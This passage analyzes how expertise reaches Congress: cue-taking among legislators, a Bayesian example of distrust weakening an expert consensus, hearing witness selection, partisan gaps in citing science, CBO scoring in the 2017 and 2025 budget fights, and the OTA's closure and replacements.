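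The size of the indirect effect is much less certain than the 80 percent figure implies. The estimate was 0.0 points in the first experiment (standard error 1.9) and 6.4 points in the second (standard error 3.0). In the second experiment, the citizen advocate's briefings barely affected the members who received them (0.7 points) but appeared to raise cosponsorship among their officemates by 4.4 points. Members the advocate did not persuade are unlikely to have persuaded their officemates, so the 4.4 points may well be due to chance, which could also have inflated the staffer's result.

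When both officemates had a briefing on the same bill, cosponsorship rose by 11.8 points, more than the two separate effects combined. Hearing about a bill from two people may therefore increase cosponsorship more than hearing about it from one. But this estimate is based on 88 cases, all from the first experiment.

An earlier study by Rogowski and Sinclair used the random assignment of office space in Congress to test whether neighbors influence each other, and found no substantial effect. This may be because members follow colleagues they have chosen to be near rather than whoever is next door.

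### When a colleague joins a committee

Fong studied cues in Congress without an experiment by looking at committee seats that open partway through a Congress, when a member dies, resigns or moves to another committee. Most committee assignments follow an election, when much else changes too. The colleague who takes the open seat then learns about the committee's subject through hearings, bill drafting and meetings.

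Fong examined 289 such assignments from 1979 to 2015 to see whether colleagues who trusted the new committee member began to vote with them more often on that committee's bills. He counted a colleague as connected to the new member if the colleague had cosponsored enough of the member's bills over the previous three Congresses: at least ten if they were from the same party, or at least five if they were from different parties. He then compared each pair with a similar pair in which neither legislator belonged to the committee.

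Before the assignment, connected colleagues voted with the new member about 73.5 percent of the time. Afterward, agreement on the committee's bills rose by 2.9 percentage points more than in the comparison pairs, or about four votes per colleague. Adding up the effects of all the committee members a typical legislator is connected to, Fong estimates that cues decide 18 percent of votes, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 32 percent.

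The 2.9-point effect is more reliable than the 18 percent total. Fong calculated the total by multiplying the effect of one new committee member by the number of committee seats that a legislator's connected colleagues hold. If several of those colleagues give the same advice on a bill, this method can count a single changed vote more than once.

Knowledge seems to explain the effect better than pressure does. If colleagues were returning favors, the effect should have been larger when the new committee member often cosponsored their bills, but it was not. Agreement also did not fall when members left a committee, although it should have if their influence came from shaping the committee's agenda.

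The effect was 4.5 points between members of different parties and 1.4 points within a party, though the margins of error are wide. Fong suggests that a specialist from a member's own party often gives the same advice as the party's leaders, so following it changes nothing. A trusted specialist from the other party is more likely to offer something new.

Fong's specialists are legislators rather than scientists, so for an expert consensus to spread this way, experts must first persuade a legislator whom others follow. Such legislators are fairly few. In Fong's data, 20 percent of members receive 67 percent of the connections, and 35 percent receive none. Persuading one well-connected committee member could matter more than briefing several members whom nobody follows, but that member could also block the experts' message by rejecting it.

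### Party leaders and party markers

Party leaders can spread a committee specialist's advice to more senators than the specialist could reach alone. If a leader accepts the advice, the leader's recommendation on the clerk's table passes it on to senators who have never spoken to the specialist. Leaders who reject the advice can use the same recommendation sheet to spread the opposite view.

In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), Zelizer cites James Curry's argument that leaders deliberately keep ordinary members uninformed to give their own information more weight. A member who first sees a long bill shortly before the vote has little chance to consult anyone else.

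Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues looked for signs of both kinds of cue by using television footage to record when senators voted in 16 votes on amendments in 2003 and 2004. They expected party leaders to vote early on heavily debated amendments, to make the party's position clear, and committee specialists to vote early on all amendments. Committee leaders and senior senators generally did vote earlier than others. This is consistent with their giving cues, but it does not show that anyone followed them.

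Expert cues probably influence legislators much less once a position on an issue signals which party someone belongs to. Members then already know how their party expects them to vote. A specialist in their own party usually repeats the party's position, and following one who disagrees risks conflict with colleagues. Members also learn little from the vote of a specialist in the other party, who would have opposed them anyway.

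Legislators sometimes vote along party lines even on technical questions. One amendment that Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues studied concerned how long Medicare patients could stay in a fallback drug plan. Few senators are likely to have had strong personal views on the contracting cycles involved, yet the Republicans and Democrats who voted split entirely along party lines.

Growing conflict between the parties has not ended cue-taking. Fong found an effect of 3.4 points from 1995 onward, compared with 2.3 points before, though the difference could be due to chance. But connections between members of different parties have become less common since 2010, so members have fewer opportunities to take cues from the other party.

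These figures are averages over many bills, most of them obscure, so they are weak evidence about issues that mark party identity. In the Niskanen Center interview, Fong contrasts gun policy, on which members have fixed positions, with the regulation of industrial loan companies, on which few arrive in Congress with strong opinions. The contrast is plausible, but his study does not test it.

### How distrust empties a consensus

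A calculation shows why expert agreement can fail to persuade someone who suspects the experts' motives. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a chemical is harmful. Five experts study it independently. Each has a 70 percent chance of reporting harm if the chemical is harmful and a 30 percent chance if it is not. All five report harm.

The legislator's updated belief depends on how likely the five reports would be if the chemical were harmful and how likely they would be if it were not. Because the legislator began at 50 percent, the new belief is the first probability divided by the sum of the two. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for a legislator who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the experts would report harm whatever they found.

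| Step | Legislator trusts the experts | Even odds that they would report harm regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of five reports if the chemical is harmful | 0.7⁵ = 0.168 | (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.168) = 0.584 |
| Chance of five reports if it is not | 0.3⁵ = 0.0024 | (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.0024) = 0.501 |
| New belief that it is harmful | 0.168 ÷ (0.168 + 0.0024) = 99% | 0.584 ÷ (0.584 + 0.501) = 54% |

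The trusting legislator becomes almost certain that the chemical is harmful, while the suspicious one barely changes their mind, because they think the five reports are nearly as likely if the chemical is safe as if it is harmful. Even a legislator who sees only a 10 percent chance that the experts would report harm whether or not it is real ends up 71 percent sure instead of 99.

Adding more experts of the same kind makes their agreement less persuasive. With ten unanimous reports and even odds that the experts are biased, the legislator's belief rises only to about 51 percent. Honest experts who are each wrong 30 percent of the time would rarely all agree, so the suspicious legislator takes unanimity as a sign of bias. More accurate experts would help, but even if honest experts never made a mistake, belief could not rise above 67 percent.

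Dissent could make the experts more convincing. If four of the five reported harm and one did not, the legislator could rule out that all five would report harm regardless, and belief in the harm would rise to about 93 percent. But a real legislator might think of other kinds of bias, and opponents of regulation would quote the dissenter.

In the same calculation, if a trusted colleague studied the evidence independently, was no more accurate than any of the experts, and also concluded that the chemical is harmful, the suspicious legislator's belief would rise from 54 to 73 percent. If the colleague instead convinced the legislator that the experts had reported honestly, it would rise to 99 percent.

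## Which experts Congress hears and cites

Legislators can weigh only the findings that reach them, and congressional committees choose many of those findings, most visibly by inviting witnesses to hearings. The witnesses make statements and answer members' questions. Hearings may gather information and opinions on legislation, examine the work of government agencies, investigate an event or, in the Senate, consider the president's nominees.

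### How a committee picks its witnesses

Nobody can testify without an invitation. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) explains that staff look for possible witnesses and often interview them before the chair sends the invitations. Committees usually try to cover a range of views, but they may invite only witnesses who share a single view. They also set the order of testimony and may schedule one witness to answer another's arguments.

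On nearly all committees, a majority of the minority party's members can demand at least one day of testimony from witnesses they choose. Senators seldom invoke this rule formally, because the parties normally agree on the witness list.

Witness panels don't necessarily reflect the balance of opinion in their profession. If 95 of 100 specialists agree, but one party invites a witness from the majority and the other invites a dissenter, the audience sees an even split. A committee chair can also leave out the majority view. An editorial in Scientific American accused Lamar Smith, then chair of the House science committee, of packing hearings with industry witnesses instead of independent researchers.

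Legislators notice who chose the witnesses. *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* (Ashtari, Abbasi and Barnert, 2023) draws on interviews with 24 legislators, staff and health policy specialists in California, where chairs also pick the witnesses for informational hearings. Interviewees said that legislators often saw these witnesses as biased. One complained that Democrats would cancel a hearing when the other side proposed witnesses with a competing view. That is one partisan's account, but witnesses who look like the chair's allies are unlikely to persuade the chair's opponents, however many other experts agree with them.

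### Researchers come early, interest groups later

For *How Are Politicians Informed* (2023), Ban, Park and You assembled records of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018. Federal agency officials made up 25 percent of the witnesses and state and local officials about 11 percent. Think tanks and universities together supplied 8.5 percent, slightly less than corporations. The share from think tanks and universities has grown over time, but committees now hear about a fifth as many witnesses as in the late 1970s, so Congress may not be hearing more researchers.

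Ban and colleagues counted words associated with analysis in House testimony to see what different witnesses contribute. Agency officials and researchers used these words most, and private citizens and religious groups used them least. In testimony of average length (about 1,900 words), an official would use roughly 32 more of them than a citizen. The count measures the style of the testimony, not whether the analysis is right.

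The mix of witnesses depends on whether the committee is considering a bill. In House legislative hearings, researchers, agency officials and corporations made up a larger share of witnesses when the committee was exploring a subject without a bill. Labor unions, trade associations and membership groups made up a larger share when there was a bill. Ban and colleagues reason that chairs without a bill are freer to use hearings to learn because they have no position to defend, and that chairs with a bill want to find out who will support it.

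Dye, in *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*, offers another explanation for part of this pattern. Dye compared the summaries of hearings from 1969 to 2021 with those of earlier hearings on the same topic. Academics made up a larger share of witnesses when a summary's language was new, and a smaller share as the issue matured and more witnesses came from think tanks and government agencies. Dye argues that universities reward people for studying problems that politicians have not yet noticed, while other organizations wait until there is demand. Committees may well hold hearings without a bill more often on newer problems, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Either way, academics are best represented when an issue is new and their field may still be divided, since an expert consensus usually takes years to form.

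Party control also affects who testifies. When the president and the House majority belonged to different parties, agency officials' share of witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points. The share of researchers rose by 2 points, from an average of 9.3 percent, and that of witnesses from Congress's own offices rose by about 1 point. The drop in agency officials appeared mainly on issues that the president emphasized in State of the Union speeches. Many government scientists count as agency officials in these data, so a committee may be less willing to hear them because the other party runs their agency. Congress's own resources also affect the mix of witnesses. Committees that had relied on its Office of Technology Assessment called fewer researchers after the office closed in 1995.

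### How members question researchers

Even when Congress invites an expert to testify, members may not ask questions in order to learn. *Scientists in Congress*, a 2026 conference paper by Ban, Park and You, examines how members questioned witnesses from universities and think tanks between 1997 and 2018. It measures grandstanding, which is how much a member's statements carry political messages instead of seeking information, and analytical engagement, which is how much the member deals with the analysis itself.

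Members of both parties grandstanded more with research witnesses than with other witnesses, particularly when the witness came from a think tank or the hearing covered a polarized issue. Republicans grandstanded more than Democrats and engaged less with the analysis, especially when the witness was a university scholar. Members with less educated constituents also grandstanded more toward researchers.

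The paper's abstract reports no effect sizes, so these differences could be large or slight. Part of the party difference may come from who invited the witness, since members have more reason to attack a witness the other side chose. Witnesses also seem to behave differently before hostile committees. In their book, Ban and colleagues find that testimony contains less analytical information in committees whose members are further apart ideologically.

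### The party gap in citing science

Citations are another way to trace which research reaches Congress. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) identifies the scientific papers cited in 49,345 congressional committee documents and 191,118 publications from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. The share of all these documents citing at least one paper rose from under 20 percent in 1995 to over 35 percent in 2020.

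Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as right-leaning ones. When control of a committee passed from Republicans to Democrats, its documents contained on average 196 more scientific citations in the following two-year Congress.

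Members of Congress did not necessarily read all these papers. Most of the committee documents are hearing transcripts and witnesses' written statements, and the party gap was largest in those. Much of that gap may therefore reflect whom each party invites. Hearings are also counted under the party in control, even when the minority's witness supplied the citation, which probably makes the parties look more alike than they are.

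Furnas and colleagues tested several other explanations. They found no sign that Republican committees made up for the difference by relying more on witnesses from outside research. If Republicans cited less science because they used hearings for political messages, the gap should have been larger on highly politicized issues, but it was not. They could not rule out that scientists, who mostly vote Democratic, produce more research on the questions Democrats care about.

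Trust in scientists may also play a part. In a survey of about 3,500 people in or around government, including congressional staff, civil servants, lobbyists and journalists, 96 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. Only 44 percent of Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans trusted them completely. Because agreement among experts is less persuasive to people who suspect bias, the same consensus is likely to influence Republicans less than Democrats.

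### How much overlap would chance produce?

About 5 to 6 percent of the cited papers appeared in documents from both parties. Most papers are cited so rarely that even two parties choosing at random would share few of them. Furnas and colleagues therefore compared the figure with a permutation baseline, an estimate of how much overlap there would be if party made no difference.

To calculate the baseline, researchers randomly shuffle the party labels on the citations, keeping the number of citations that each paper received and that each party made. They count the papers that now have citations from both parties and repeat the shuffle many times. Suppose 80 papers have one citation each, 20 have two, and each party made half of the 120 citations. Only the 20 papers with two citations can be shared, and each has about an even chance of getting one label from each party, so the baseline is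 about 10 shared papers. If the real number is 5, the parties overlap half as much as they would by chance.

The baseline overlap was 12 to 13 percent, more than double the observed overlap. Committees of both parties had cited 31 percent of the papers with at least two citations, compared with an expected 59 percent. For think tanks, the figures were 21 and 51 percent.

In a later article, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) combined the two kinds of document and found that both sides cited 6.7 percent of papers, compared with 14.1 percent expected by chance. For committee documents alone, the shares were 14.9 and 20.8 percent. This shortfall is smaller than the one in the first article, so the direction of the result in Congress is more certain than its size.

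The baseline may be somewhat too high. Several hearings in the same Congress may cite a paper because its subject is in the news, and those hearings all get the label of the party in control. A think tank may cite a favorite paper in report after report. Shuffling the labels breaks up these clusters, which makes the real citations look more partisan by comparison.

Shared papers were relatively common in research on markets and regulation, taxation, health care costs and drug prices. They were scarce in work on environmental governance, global development, and gender, race and social inequality. Even economics had only about half the overlap expected by chance, and computer science had 20 to 25 percent. Furnas and Wang do not explain the figure for computer science. The parties may have cited research on different problems in computing, so the low overlap doesn't necessarily mean they disagree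 about the findings. The congressional documents end with the Congress that finished in January 2021.

The papers that both sides cited were also older and had far more citations from other scientists than the typical paper in their field. Furnas and Wang suggest that evidence may need time to accumulate before both parties use it. But neither article measured whether experts agreed with the papers, so a paper cited by both sides may not reflect expert consensus.

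### Same issue, different questions

The parties might cite different papers because they work on different subjects. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, for example, was more likely to cite research on abortion and gun violence under Democratic control, and research on health insurance costs and opioids under Republican control. To control for this, Furnas and colleagues matched documents with nearly identical titles. The overlap in what the parties cited was still far below what chance would produce, and documents from the same side cited more similar research than documents from opposite sides.

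In one matched pair of documents on the minimum wage, the left-of-center Urban Institute cited several papers on how a higher minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the right-of-center Employment Policies Institute cited almost exclusively papers on employment and labor supply. Of the 62 papers they cited between them, only one appeared in both documents.

Both documents could describe their papers accurately, because whether a higher minimum wage reduces inequality and whether it eliminates jobs are different questions. Economists could agree fully on both, and the two think tanks could still disagree because each would begin with the question whose answer suited it. Expert consensus makes it harder to find a respectable paper that contradicts a finding, but a politician can often avoid the finding by turning to a different question.

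Two parties can cite the same paper without accepting the same facts. In Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science?* (2026), Furnas notes that one side may sometimes cite a paper favorably and the other unfavorably. He is somewhat comforted that both had to engage with it.

### Deciding, justifying and reframing

Counting citations also cannot show how legislators used the research. Carol Weiss distinguished between using research to make a decision, to justify one already made, and to understand a problem differently. A committee might lower a speed limit because a study found that lower limits save lives, or cite the study to defend a limit it had already chosen. The study might also lead members to see road design, as well as driver behavior, as a cause of road deaths.

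Weiss thought the third use was widespread in government. She argued in 1977 that officials turn to research more to orient themselves to problems than to find solutions, according to *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake*. But she saw little of this when she interviewed congressional committee staff for *Congressional committees as users of analysis* (Weiss 1989). Staff used analysis mainly for political advantage, though they also took it seriously as a warning of problems and guidance on particular issues. Interviews may miss some reframing, because people who absorb an idea over several years may forget that it came from research.

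More recent interviews suggest that congressional offices still use science mainly to justify positions they already hold. For *Science communication in Congress* (2023), Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues interviewed 58 congressional staff who handled energy, natural resources and science. According to *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*, a summary by the animal advocacy research group Faunalytics, 73 percent of the staff's use of science supported a position their office already held, and 19 percent helped to form a new one. Scientists and engineers on temporary fellowships in Congress gave almost the same answers, so a lack of scientific training does not seem to explain the pattern.

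The 73 percent figure overstates how often science had no influence on decisions. Akerlof and colleagues classified each use by whether the office already had a position on the issue. An office that had long favored cleaner energy and used research to choose between two subsidies would count as supporting an established position, even though the research determined its choice. Most staff, whether or not their office already had a position, said they used science to develop or amend legislation. The topics were also unusually polarized, and offices may have more open questions on less divisive ones.

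Even when a chair publicly thanks witnesses, it can be unclear how the chair used their testimony. At a 2023 hearing on artificial intelligence, Senator Richard Blumenthal told witnesses that he could tie the proposals in his legislative framework to specific comments by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and others who had testified. He may have taken the proposals from the testimony or used it to support proposals he already had.

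### When interest groups carry the research

Research can also affect Congress by changing who lobbies. Esterling (2004), in *The Political Economy of Expertise*, argues that interest groups can improve policy by pressing Congress to assess research, because these groups favor policies likely to succeed and avoid those too likely to fail. On this account, good evidence that a policy works mobilizes its supporters and weakens the opposition.

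Suppose an industry would gain $10 million from a program if it works and nothing if it fails, and a $4 million lobbying campaign would guarantee its adoption. The campaign is worth paying for only if the program has more than a 40 percent chance of working. Research that raises the industry's estimate of that chance from 30 to 70 percent would give the industry a reason to lobby, even if no legislator read the research.

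The argument depends on how clear the evidence is. One of Esterling's cases is emissions trading, in which companies buy and sell permits to pollute. Experiments by the Environmental Protection Agency had given people some confidence in it before Congress acted. In another case, school choice, the concepts themselves were ambiguous, which left each side more room to read the research its own way.

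Good evidence for a policy can also strengthen opposition to it. A company that would lose sales under an effective ban on a chemical has more reason to fight the ban if research shows that the ban would work.

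## The Congressional Budget Office and the Office of Technology Assessment

In the early 1970s Congress created two expert offices of its own, partly to depend less on specialists who worked for the president. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), founded in 1972, studied the likely effects of new technologies until Congress closed it in 1995. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), founded under a 1974 law, still estimates how nearly every bill that gets out of committee would affect federal spending, revenue and the deficit. Both offices were nonpartisan, and neither told Congress which policies to adopt.

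### How the CBO scores a bill

A CBO score is the office's official estimate of a bill's effect on the budget. CBO starts with a baseline, a projection of spending and revenue over ten years. CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* explains that the baseline generally assumes current laws will stay as they are, even if Congress is likely to change them. The baseline is meant as a benchmark rather than a forecast.

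Analysts then estimate how the bill would change those amounts, usually over five or ten years. They include likely changes in behavior, such as more people claiming a benefit, but normally leave out effects on the size of the economy. For tax bills, they use estimates from the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation. They aim for the middle of the range of likely outcomes.

The choice of baseline can affect a bill's score more than anything the analysts do afterward. Suppose a tax cut costs $100 billion a year and will expire after the first year of the ten-year window. The baseline includes $100 billion of extra revenue in each of the other nine years, so a bill to make the tax cut permanent scores as costing $900 billion. If the baseline instead included the tax cut for all ten years, the same bill would score as costing nothing, even though the government would borrow the same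 amount.

The ten-year window also affects the score. If a program for young children costs $5 billion a year and pays for itself twenty years later, when the children earn more and pay more tax, it scores as a $50 billion loss. Sarin argues in *Broken Budgeting* that such rules work against progressive policies even though the analysts are neutral. Sarin served in the Treasury under President Biden and favors many of those policies. The criticism of the window is sound, but the window can also make any kind of bill look less expensive if its main costs come after year ten.

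### How a number becomes an obstacle

The CBO's estimates are advisory, and their force comes from the budget rules. CBO's guide to its methods explains that the House and Senate Budget Committees enforce those rules and may use the office's estimates to do so, but don't have to.

When a bill breaks a budget rule, any senator can raise a point of order, a formal objection that can stop the bill. It takes 60 votes to set aside most of these objections. A bill with 55 supporters may therefore pass only if its estimated budget effects are within the limits.

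Scores matter most in reconciliation, the procedure that lets certain budget bills pass the Senate without a filibuster. Congress first adopts instructions that tell committees how much to change spending, revenue or the deficit, and the resulting bill has to meet those targets. It also cannot include measures that raise the deficit in any year after the period the instructions cover, unless other savings offset them. Republicans complied with this rule in their 2017 tax law by setting most of its tax cuts for individuals to expire after 2025.

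### Drafting to the score

Members often see an estimate long before the public does. The CBO answers thousands of requests for technical assistance a year, many from committee staff comparing versions of a proposal. It keeps these preliminary estimates confidential until the proposal is public, so that sponsors can revise or drop a bill without embarrassment.

The law professors Lisa Bressman and Abbe Gluck surveyed 137 congressional counsel about how they draft legislation. Sarin cites their finding that drafters routinely change a bill's text to meet a budgetary goal. One drafter told them that in tax and spending programs "you live and die by the score."

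The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that expanded health insurance, shows what such drafting can look like. President Obama had asked for a plan costing about $900 billion over ten years. The law's main insurance subsidies began in 2014, which lowered the cost estimate for 2010 to 2019 because it included only six years of them. The score was probably not the only reason for the delay, since states and insurers needed time to prepare.

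Legislators also wait for the CBO's cost estimates. In 2021, some House members refused to vote on Build Back Better, President Biden's social spending bill, until the CBO finished its estimate. In 2023, members of both chambers complained that slow estimates were delaying a farm bill.

The cost estimates are rough. Analysts estimated that Biden's plan for universal preschool would cost $109 billion over a decade, but they had to guess which states would join and how many parents would enroll their children. Sarin argues that policymakers trust such figures because the people producing them have no stake in the result, not because the figures are exact. Philip Joyce, the office's historian, likewise attributes its standing to its decision to act as an arbiter and never recommend a policy.

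### The health-care repeal of 2017

In 2017 Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency, and they tried to use reconciliation to repeal much of the Affordable Care Act. The CBO estimated how many more people would be uninsured under each bill and how it would affect the deficit.

| Bill | Estimated increase in uninsured people by 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| House bill, March version | 24 million | Leaders canceled the vote |
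| House bill, amended | 23 million (published after the vote) | Passed 217–213 |
| Senate replacement bill | 22 million (before late amendments) | Failed 43–57 |
| Repeal without a replacement | 32 million | Failed 45–55 |
| Narrow "skinny" repeal | 16 million | Failed 49–51 |

The budget rules did little to stop these bills. The instructions required at least $1 billion in savings from each of two committees in each chamber, and the CBO expected far larger savings, including $119 billion from the bill the House passed. The rules did not penalize a bill for leaving people uninsured. If the coverage estimates had an effect, it was by persuading senators or giving opponents an alarming number to publicize.

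The CBO's estimates persuaded some legislators, or at least gave them a reason they could state in public. Senator Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine, cited the estimate of 22 million when she announced that she would not help bring the Senate bill to the floor. But 49 of the 52 Republican senators voted for the skinny repeal after seeing its estimate, and John McCain, whose vote defeated it, objected mainly to the rushed process. The House had passed its bill three weeks before the CBO published an estimate of the final text.

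The estimates may have been decisive anyway, because one more vote for the repeal would have produced a tie for the vice president to break. Nobody can be sure, because governors, hospitals and patient groups were also fighting the repeal, often by quoting the CBO.

The Senate replacement bill needed 60 votes because it included late amendments that the CBO had not scored. It won only 43, short of even a simple majority, so the missing score did not change the outcome.

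The estimates were also less certain than a single figure suggests. Much of the predicted loss of coverage came from ending the penalty for going without insurance. In 2018 the CBO reduced its estimate of that effect by about a third.

### The budget law of 2025

The 2025 budget law was a better test of how the CBO's score works as a rule. Republicans wanted to make the expiring 2017 tax cuts permanent, again through reconciliation. The CBO estimated that the enacted version would add about $3.4 trillion to deficits from 2025 to 2034, measured against current law. It later put the total for all laws from that year's session at $3.5 trillion, a figure reproduced by the Criminal Law Library Blog, so this law accounts for nearly all of the total.

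Permanent tax cuts would also raise deficits after 2034, which the reconciliation rule forbids without offsetting savings. Senate Republicans avoided this restriction by measuring the bill against a baseline that assumed the expiring tax cuts would continue. The CBO estimated that the Senate bill would reduce deficits by about $500 billion relative to that baseline. It published both figures. Democrats objected to the change, but the Senate upheld it 53–47. The bill then passed the Senate 51–50 on Vice President Vance's vote, and the House 218–214.

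The change of baseline left the CBO's findings intact but removed most of their procedural force. A majority that sets its own rules can loosen them when they become inconvenient, but must then expect the other party to do the same.

The evidence in the score also failed to stop the bill. Members had the score and an analysis of the bill's economic effects before they voted. A few Republicans opposed the bill over its cost, but too few to defeat it. Others disputed the estimate and predicted that economic growth would cover much of the cost. The CBO also estimated that about 10 million more people would be uninsured by 2034, fewer than in any of the 2017 estimates.

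The score may still have influenced the bill. The drafters made several new tax breaks temporary and cut Medicaid and clean-energy tax credits, all of which lowered the official cost. Concern about the deficit could have led to some of the same choices. The score seems to constrain an ordinary provision that has to compete for room in a bill more than it constrains the policy a majority most wants.

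### The CBO's position in 2026

Demand for CBO's work remains high. *The Congressional Budget Office’s Mission and How the Fiscal Year 2027 Budget* (CBO, 2026) reports that the office analyzed 2,809 amendments that 419 members proposed to the annual defense bill. The office nearly always finishes an estimate before a bill reaches the floor.

In *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations*, CBO director Swagel told a House subcommittee that the office would have to shrink from 274 positions to about 268 in 2026. He asked for $76.3 million for the following year, enough for 285 employees. The budget was tight partly because of cybersecurity costs after somebody broke into some of the office's email in fall 2025.

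The CBO has also lost its legal right to see the data it used to model student loans and Pell grants, which help students from lower-income families, since a change in how the Education Department gets income records. Congress would have to amend the tax code to restore access. Until it does, the CBO's estimates of student-aid bills will probably get worse, even though the office's role in procedure has not changed.

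### How the OTA worked

The OTA produced technology assessments, which are expert studies that set out a technology's likely effects and the policy options for dealing with them. According to *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history by the Congressional Research Service, the OTA completed about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents on subjects such as defense, energy and health care.

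A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed the Office of Technology Assessment. Committee chairs could request a study for themselves, for the committee's senior minority member or for a majority of the committee. The board could also order one, and the director could start one after consulting the board. Individual members could not request a study on their own. Staff consulted outside specialists and affected groups, and often took 18 months or more to publish a report.

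The OTA's reports laid out options and the arguments for and against each, but did not recommend one. Jon Peha, an engineering professor, contrasts this with the National Academies, the private body that Congress often asks for scientific advice. The Academies generally gather experts to agree on a recommendation, and Peha argues that many members of Congress would rather have a trustworthy account of their choices. The OTA was therefore not mainly a way to tell Congress what experts agreed it should do, though it could report where they agreed on the facts.

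The Office of Technology Assessment's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 dollars. Congress capped the agency's permanent staff at 143 for most of its last decade, and outside contractors did much of the work.

### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won the House in 1994 for the first time in four decades and promised to shrink the government, starting with Congress. Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee on the legislative budget, said that the OTA had done a good job but that other agencies did the same work. The OTA's defenders replied that auditors and general researchers could not replace a staff of scientists. Amo Houghton, another Republican, proposed moving most of the office's money and analysts to the Congressional Research Service, but the final law closed the office without the transfer.

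Critics also complained that reports arrived after Congress had made its decision, and some accused the office of bias. The sharpest dispute concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In 1984 the Pentagon asked the OTA to withdraw a skeptical paper on missile defense, and the OTA declined. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, charged that OTA staff had put discrediting the plan ahead of balanced analysis, but in the same paper it praised the office's quality controls.

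People who knew the office still disagree about which of these complaints mattered. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) quotes former staff member M. Granger Morgan, who wrote just after the closure that the office was small and got lost in a rush to cut. Morgan has since also pointed to the missile-defense work. Saving money cannot be the whole explanation, since the OTA cost less than 1 percent of Congress's budget. But a new majority looking for something to abolish could close it without upsetting many voters.

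The political scientist Bruce Bimber, who wrote a history of the OTA, argues that the office stayed neutral to survive, because an agency that answers to many committees and both parties makes enemies if it sides with anyone. *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes how the OTA learned this. By 1977 its founding director had resigned, the board's senior Republican had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. The board then stopped choosing staff and advisory panels, and by 1988 the Associated Press was calling the office a "nonpartisan player" in a headline.

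In Bimber's account, the same neutrality left the office with few defenders, because a report that fairly sets out four options gives no party or lobby a strong reason to fight for the office that wrote it. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the closure to too few members using the office.

The second explanation seems stronger, because the CBO is also neutral and has survived angering both parties. The Congressional Research Service, which also only gives advice, survived 1995 with cuts. But it answers questions from every member's office, whereas a new member who didn't run a committee could not order an OTA study and might never have felt the need for one.

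### What happened to scientific testimony

Researchers' testimony dropped after the OTA closed, which is surprising because one might have expected committees to call more outside experts to make up for the loss. Ban and colleagues measured the drop using difference-in-differences, a method that compares how two groups change over the same period.

They treated the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology as the two with the most to lose, and used the other House committees as the comparison group. The two committees requested 55 reports from the OTA between 1990 and 1995, while the Small Business Committee requested one. The data covered hearings on legislation from 1987 to 2000.

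A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because many things changed in Congress in 1995. The method therefore subtracts the change in the comparison group:

effect = (change in committees that relied on the OTA) − (change in other committees)

Suppose that researchers' share of witnesses fell from 7.3 to 5.0 percent in the first group and from 7.3 to 6.8 percent in the second. The first group lost 2.3 percentage points, but 0.5 of those points look like a general decline. The estimated effect of the closure would be the remaining 1.8 points.

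The real estimate was about that size. Researchers had made up 7.3 percent of witnesses on average before 1995, and the closure appears to have cut their share in the two committees by at least 24 percent, or roughly two fewer researchers per 100 witnesses. The drop lasted through the following Congresses. The total number of witnesses in these committees also fell at first but soon recovered.

The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way if the OTA had stayed open. Ban and colleagues found no sign that the groups were already diverging before 1995, which supports the assumption but cannot prove it. The new majority also cut committee staff that year. Subtracting the comparison group removes the effect of those cuts only if they hurt both groups equally, and committees that hold technical hearings may need staff more than others. The affected group has only two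 committees, so a new chair's preferences in one of them could also account for much of the result.

The finding is still plausible. OTA staff knew which scientists worked on a question and could help committees judge between them, so losing the office made it harder to find good witnesses. If this is right, experts inside Congress bring in outside experts rather than replace them. The study did not test whether the missing testimony changed any law.

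### What replaced the OTA

Congress gradually gave some of the work to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its auditing agency. The GAO published 16 technology assessments from 2002 to early 2020. In 2019 it set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 staff and plans for as many as 140. By September 2025 the GAO had, by its own count, published nearly 40 assessments since the team began, along with short explainers on subjects such as AI agents.

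Also in 2019, the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), a nonprofit that advises governments, finished a study ordered by Congress. It found that committee staff had fallen by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015, and it recommended strengthening the GAO team and the Congressional Research Service. It also proposed a congressional science and technology adviser who would help members use what those agencies produce. NAPA did not assess whether to bring back the OTA. One panel member, Michael McCord, explained that Congress had declined to do so for 25 years, which raised doubts about whether support for a new office would last.

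Harvard's Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* instead favors both a stronger GAO team and a new OTA, each with its own specialties. Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it could reopen the office simply by funding it. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same amount.

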